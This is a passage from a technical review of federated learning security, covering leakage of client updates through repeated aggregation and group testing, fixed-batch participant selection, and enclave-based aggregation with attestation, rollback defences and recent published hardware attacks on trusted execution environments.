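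### Evidence from repeated rounds

Ordinary secure aggregation has the same weakness when the server picks different endpoints each round. Güler and colleagues (2021) prove in *Securing Secure Aggregation* that if the server randomly selects a fixed share of the $N$ endpoints each round, the participation matrix has full rank after $N$ rounds with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-c'N}$, where $c'$ is a positive constant.

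They then tried least squares on a model that had nearly finished training on MNIST. In each of 40 rounds, the server picked eight of the 40 endpoints at random. The average squared error was 0.17% of the squared length of an endpoint's model, which corresponds to an error of about 4% of its length. But this compares the error with the whole model, not with the update. Late in training, all the endpoints' models are close to the shared one, so the updates may be shorter than the error. The experiment therefore does not show that the server could recover the updates well enough to reconstruct data.

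*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) considers a server that does not know who took part in each round. The attack uses device logs that count how often each endpoint trained, for instance three times in rounds 1 to 5. For each endpoint, it searches for a column of the participation matrix, made up of zeros and ones, that fits both the logs and the totals. It then solves for the updates. The attack assumes that the server can hold the model fixed, and it treats any remaining changes in the updates as noise. The paper reports success with up to thousands of participants. If the server already knows the participation matrix, the problem reduces to linear regression. A server that runs FedGT or SHARE always knows the matrix because it chose the groups.

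Splitting the information between two servers does not necessarily prevent this kind of algebra. In LSFL, an earlier system, each endpoint adds noise to its model for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other. The second server then sends the first the difference between half of each noisy model and the average model. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DSFL* that a single endpoint can break this protection by telling the first server what it sent to the second. The first server can then work out the average model and use it to recover everyone else's model. Their replacement filters endpoints by group and keeps a credit score for each one.

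### How much FedGT's groups hide

FedGT's groups overlap, but the server cannot solve for 15 updates from only eight totals. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection depends on how few updates can remain mixed together in any combination of the totals. In their main design the minimum is four, so they equate its privacy with that of secure aggregation among four endpoints. For 30 endpoints, they used 12 groups of six, which gave a minimum of six.

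Four may not be enough, because the text attack by Shrikanth and colleagues worked on the average of just four endpoints' updates.

The server can also learn more from overlapping groups than the number of updates in each total suggests. If the updates are independent and vary equally, the server's best linear estimate of an endpoint's update would capture 25% of its variation using separate groups of four, but 8/15, or 53%, on average using FedGT's eight overlapping totals.

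Excluding an endpoint can weaken the protection further. In the seven-endpoint example, every combination of the three group totals mixes at least four updates. Suppose the server finds that endpoint 5 is malicious and then obtains the total of the other six endpoints' updates from the same round. Subtracting group 2's total leaves a sum of only two updates, those of endpoints 1 and 4. The proof by Xhemrishi and colleagues covers the group totals but not this additional total.

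Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, likewise object that FedGT exposes the totals of particular subgroups. They propose a score that needs only the total across all endpoints. Each endpoint measures how well the model performs with only its own update, and again with every update except its own. The server then scores each endpoint from the others' reports, so no endpoint can directly raise its own score. This requires a shared test set, and Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that endpoints neither collude nor run sybils.

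### Keeping the same endpoints together

The server can prevent separation by choosing participants differently. The scheme from So and colleagues divides the endpoints into fixed batches of size $T$, and either all members of a batch take part in a round or none do. With eight endpoints in batches of two, the server might pick endpoints 1, 2, 5 and 6 in one round and 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the next. It could never separate 5 from 6, however many rounds it observed and whether or not its calculations were linear.

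They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 120 endpoints, 12 of which trained in each round. Endpoints dropped out at random between 10% and 50% of the time.

| Batch size | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| 12 | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Batches of up to six caused no loss of accuracy. Batches of 12 did much worse because one missing member makes the whole batch unavailable. Even if each endpoint dropped out 10% of the time, all 12 would be present in just 28% of rounds. When endpoints held different data, the small batches did better than random selection because the server also evened out how often each endpoint took part.

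So and colleagues also prove that only fixed batches can achieve their guarantee, which requires that anything the server can calculate from the totals consists of sets of at least $T$ updates, with equal weight on every update in a set. Members of a batch always appear in the same totals, so the server cannot tell which of them is malicious. With batches of six, excluding one attacker could also exclude five honest endpoints. Group testing needs every endpoint to have a different pattern of membership, so it cannot meet the guarantee for any $T$ above 1.

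FedGT relies on a weaker guarantee that allows unequal weights, which leaves some room for compromise between privacy and detection. The server can identify one attacker among seven endpoints from three group totals, but it would need seven independent totals to recover every update. This room shrinks as attackers become more common. To distinguish every set of up to five attackers among 15 endpoints, the server would need at least 13 tests, nearly as many as there are endpoints.

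### When the server learns only a pass or fail

FedGT's final calculation uses the test results, not the totals. The server could identify attackers just as well if something else tested each group and revealed only whether it passed. In the three-endpoint example, the server would learn that A+B and A+C failed and that B+C passed, which still points to A, but it would have no vectors to add or subtract. With eight groups, it would learn at most eight bits instead of eight vectors as long as the model.

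In both FedGT and FPP, the server reads the totals. FedGT's server uses them to run the tests. FPP judges each round from the reported errors, but its server still uses the round's total to build the next model. To hide the totals, a system would have to run the tests under encryption or inside protected hardware.

Pass-or-fail answers are also safe only if the server cannot choose the test. A malicious server might be able to test whether the dot product of a group's total and one patient's gradient exceeds a limit it chooses. Each answer could halve the range of possible values, so 20 answers would locate the dot product to within about a millionth of the original range. If the server did this for A+B, B+C and A+C while the updates stayed fixed, it could use the same algebra as before to find each endpoint's dot product, then use those to test which hospital had trained on that patient's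 record.

Acting on the results can leak information too. Suppose the server receives the total for all seven endpoints in one round, excludes endpoint 5, and receives the total for the other six in the next. The difference between the totals is endpoint 5's update plus any changes in the other endpoints' updates between rounds. If the accusation was false, the server may have exposed an honest hospital whose patients were unusual. The server could avoid this leak by testing the groups before it receives any total that includes the accused endpoint. FPP cannot do this because it tests a model only after adding up the updates.

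## Inspecting updates inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets a defence read every update while the server's operator sees only encrypted data. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and prevents other programs, including the operating system, from accessing it. FoolsGold and FLDetector can run inside the enclave as ordinary code, without special protocols to find a median or compare two records, but endpoints have to trust the processor.

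### From attestation to the new model

An endpoint must first use remote attestation to check that it is talking to a genuine enclave running the right code.

1. The processor computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the code in the enclave.
2. The enclave creates a key pair for Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The processor puts the public key and the hash in a report and signs it with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
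3. The endpoint checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code it expects.
4. The endpoint and the enclave agree on a secret key, and the endpoint uses it to encrypt its update.
5. The enclave decrypts the updates, runs the defence and releases only the new model.

Attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is safe, so outsiders need to be able to read the code. The released model can also reveal too much, as when Krum selects a single update.

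Hashemi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML*, built an early system of this kind with Multi-Krum and Intel's SGX enclaves. The enclave was slow at calculating the distance between every pair of updates (2,016 pairs for 64 endpoints), so it hid each update with a random mask and passed the calculation to two graphics processors (GPUs) outside.

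Suppose A's update is (1, 0) and B's is (2, 1), and the enclave gives them the masks (4, 1) and (1, 2) respectively. The first GPU receives the updates plus their masks, (5, 1) and (3, 3), and computes a squared distance of 8. The second receives the updates minus their masks, (−3, −1) and (1, −1), and computes 16. The total is 24, which is twice the squared distance between the updates (2 × 2) plus twice the squared distance between the masks (2 × 10). If every pair of masks is the same distance apart, the masks add the same amount to every pair's total, so Multi-Krum's ranking doesn't change.

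With 64 endpoints training on CIFAR-10, this was more than six times as fast as running the whole check in the enclave. Masking and encryption caused most of the remaining overhead, and the endpoints' training took longer than everything the server did. But anyone who sees what both GPUs receive can add the two versions and halve the result to get the update. Hashemi and colleagues assume that the GPUs don't collude, although their tests used two GPUs in the same server. FLDetector might not need the GPUs, because it calculates far fewer distances.

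### Old copies and second copies

An enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so a state-based defence has to save its records outside the enclave. The enclave seals the records, meaning it encrypts them with a key that only an enclave running the same code can obtain, and the operator stores them. The operator can't read the sealed records but can restore an old copy, which is called a rollback attack, or start two enclaves from the same copy, which is called a forking attack.

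A rollback can disable the defence. In the earlier example, FoolsGold needed two rounds of records to detect sybils B and C. If an operator restored the empty record before every round, the enclave could compare only the updates from that round, and the sybils would take turns controlling the model.

Rollback also threatens privacy, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, show. The operator lets the enclave average all $k$ updates, restores its earlier state and runs the round again without endpoint $j$. If the two averages are $G_1$ and $G_2$, the missing update is

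$$\Delta_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2$$

In round 1 of the example, the average of all three updates is (1/3, 2/3) and the average without A is (0, 1). A's update is therefore (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0).

Krum is also vulnerable. The operator can remove endpoints one at a time until the result changes, which usually shows whose update Krum had selected. The operator can then leave that endpoint out and repeat the search. With 50 endpoints, this takes at most 1,225 runs, because the searches follow one another and their lengths add up. Wu and colleagues give a factorial limit, which multiplies the lengths instead.

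An operator can also interfere without a rollback, by withholding messages from the enclave. In a test on CIFAR-10, an operator who excluded endpoints with pictures of a chosen class cut the model's accuracy on that class to 12.5%.

Wu and colleagues' system, DIST-FL, raised that figure to 84.0%. It uses $2f + 1$ servers, of which up to $f$ may be malicious. One server lists the updates it has received, and the others send it any that are missing. The first server can combine the updates only after $f + 1$ servers have confirmed the list, so at least one honest server must have confirmed it. The enclaves then enter the encrypted result in a shared ledger that no single operator can roll back.

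Training took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds for a single enclave. DIST-FL stores no endpoint records, but its ledger could hold a hash of the latest ones. That would make an old copy detectable without the servers exchanging the records themselves.

### Endpoints as auditors

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a single-server system that prevents rollback by having endpoints check the server's work. The system is designed to protect the participation history and the random seeds behind correlated noise, which partly cancels across rounds. A malicious operator who forked that state could cancel the noise and isolate one endpoint's contribution.

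The system relies on an evidence chain, a list of signed entries that each contain the hash of the previous one. A round has four steps.

1. The operator starts a new enclave and gives it the sealed state and the chain.
2. The enclave sends the latest hash and a fresh random number to the auditors named in the last entry.
3. Each auditor checks the attestation and confirms that it recognises the chain. It signs only if it has not already signed for the same hash.
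4. Once enough auditors have signed, the enclave adds an entry naming the next auditors, whom it picks at random, and combines the updates.

If the operator restores an old copy, the auditors for that point in the chain will refuse to sign again. Random selection prevents the operator from filling the panel with sybils.

For ten million phones and 10,000 rounds, 129 auditors per round keep the chance of a successful attack during the whole run to at most one in 100 million, if 10% of phones are corrupt and 10% of available phones drop out. The chance that too few auditors respond in some round is also at most one in 100 million. Each auditor downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes. Only about one phone in eight would ever have to audit a round.

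Much of this would also apply to endpoint records. In a group of ten hospitals, every hospital could audit every round. If each copy of the record needed seven signatures, two competing copies would need 14. Three hospitals colluding with the operator could sign both copies, but the seven honest hospitals would each sign only one, so the total would be 13, one short of the number needed.

However, the order of the steps would have to change. The enclave can regenerate the noise from its seed and read the participation history from the chain, but FoolsGold's records depend on updates that arrive after the auditors have signed. The enclave would need to add a second entry with a hash of the new records and have auditors approve it before releasing the model. Otherwise, the operator could take the model, claim the enclave had crashed and keep the round out of the records.

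### Attacks on the enclave itself

These protocols assume that nobody can read or alter the enclave's memory, but researchers have repeatedly done both since 2025. Some attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory and its socket. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 (*TEE.fail*, 2026). Current server enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way (*TEE Anchor*, 2026), so an observer can build a dictionary of encrypted values. Gradients take too many different values for this to be easy, but Chuang and colleagues used the method on a fully updated Intel machine to extract the keys that sign attestation reports.

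Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, too little for FLARE's 4.5 gigabytes of records for 100 endpoints. Intel switched to the weaker encryption to support up to a terabyte.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that blocks chosen writes to memory so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. An attacker can install it in one brief visit. The researchers used it on Intel's TDX to read a protected virtual machine and forge attestation reports.

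Other attacks work through software alone. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two against SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines. Mior disrupts the chip's start-up so that the host can read and change protected memory, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts. Skyfall recovers data left in the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

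A side-channel attack infers secrets from signs such as timing or memory access patterns. In response to one such attack on TDX, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises developers to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secret data. FoolsGold's filter for indicative features could break that rule if it read only the parameters it selected.

| Attack | Access needed | Processors | Makers' response |
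|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Interposer and control of the operating system | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 | Both call physical attacks out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop | Interposer and control of the host's software | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Researchers informed both makers before publication |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | AMD Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 possibly | Firmware dated August 2026; update for server makers planned for December |
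| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Microcode dated August 2026; update for server makers planned for November |
| TDXRay | Control of the host | Intel processors with TDX | Developers should protect their own code |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) set out the companies' positions on TEE.fail. Guarded data centres make physical attacks harder, but the guards usually work for the operator that the enclave is supposed to keep out. Hospitals could reduce this risk by renting the server from a cloud provider with no stake in the model. They would also need to confirm where the machine is, and Intel says owners can identify the machines they control during attestation.

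An attacker may not need to break the enclave to read a client's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into attested TLS, which combines attestation with ordinary transport encryption. A client can verify a genuine enclave and still encrypt its data for a malicious machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

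### What a broken enclave gives away

An attacker who can read the enclave's memory gets every update in the current round unencrypted. The attacker also gets every endpoint's record and probably the key that seals the records, which would decrypt any older copies in storage. An attacker who can also change the memory could clear a sybil's record or cut a hospital's weight to zero.

A stolen attestation key does not decrypt old messages, but it lets the attacker run a fake enclave on any machine. Endpoints would see a valid report, send their updates to the fake enclave, and have no obvious way to notice.

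The damage could be worse in the keyboard system that Daly and colleagues describe, because phones upload training data instead of updates. An attacker who broke the enclave could read what people had typed without reconstructing it from gradients. The system's key service also gives decryption keys to enclaves that pass attestation, so a fake enclave that passed might obtain keys to stored uploads unless the service checked which machine sent the request. A time limit on each upload reduces the amount of data at risk.

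### Systems in use at large companies

Google now trains models for its Android keyboard in this system, which runs on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Each phone encrypts its data under a policy that names the exact programs allowed to process it. Google publishes the policies and programs in a public log, and phones check the log before uploading.

The system already handles the rollback problem for training. Daly and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-round run that releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. A new enclave may resume from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Otherwise it could release a second noisy model for the same round, and the two together would reveal more than either alone. A state-based defence could store its records in the same saved state.

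Daly and colleagues' description of their system includes no step that screens individual contributions for poisoning. Attackers have fewer options than in ordinary federated learning. The enclave computes the gradients itself, so a phone can upload false data but not an arbitrary vector. FLDetector would be of little use, because gradients computed correctly from false data still change with the model as FLDetector predicts. FoolsGold might still catch sybils that upload similar false labels, and it would not have to wait for phones to return, because one upload can serve many rounds.

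In Meta's Papaya system, which is closer to the usual design, phones compute their own gradients and an SGX enclave combines them, according to Daly and colleagues. Wu and colleagues class Papaya as vulnerable to both replay and biased selection because it assumes an honest-but-curious server. They say that an earlier Google design prevents replay, but that its operator could still exclude chosen phones.

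Google also uses enclaves for statistics, at first to find new words that people type on its keyboard. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a later system for the Pixel phone's Recorder app, in which a language model inside the enclave answers questions such as whether a user seems frustrated. The system adds up the answers with differential privacy. It is a useful precedent for inspecting individual records in an enclave, though it measures how people use the app and does not look for attackers.

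Intel's OpenFL puts enclaves on the endpoints as well. The server's enclave can then check which training code an endpoint ran before it accepts the update. This stops an attacker from inventing an update, but not from training on false data.

### Trusting a chip or trusting other endpoints

Encrypted computation keeps updates private only while the number of colluding participants stays below a threshold. An enclave has no such threshold. Even if nine of ten hospitals colluded, they could not decrypt the tenth's update, although they could still recover it from a plain average by subtracting their own. But every participant has to trust the chip's maker, the code and anyone who can physically reach the server. A single hardware flaw can expose everyone's updates at once.

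Even when they work as intended, systems such as BREA and RFLPA show the server distances or scores that can help it test guesses about an endpoint's data. An enclave can keep these values hidden from the server and release only the model.

Enclaves are also usually much faster. Wu and colleagues compared DIST-FL with a cryptographic system that split the calculation among three parties. The cryptographic system was slightly faster for a 0.9-megabyte model but took about four times as long for larger ones.

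Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels in enclaves. The cryptographic layer in their statistics system protects against these, but it would also prevent FoolsGold and FLDetector from reading individual updates. A hospital consortium could instead split its records into secret shares and have each hospital process its shares in its own enclave. An attacker would then have to break into several enclaves at different sites to read a single record, but the calculations would again be slower.
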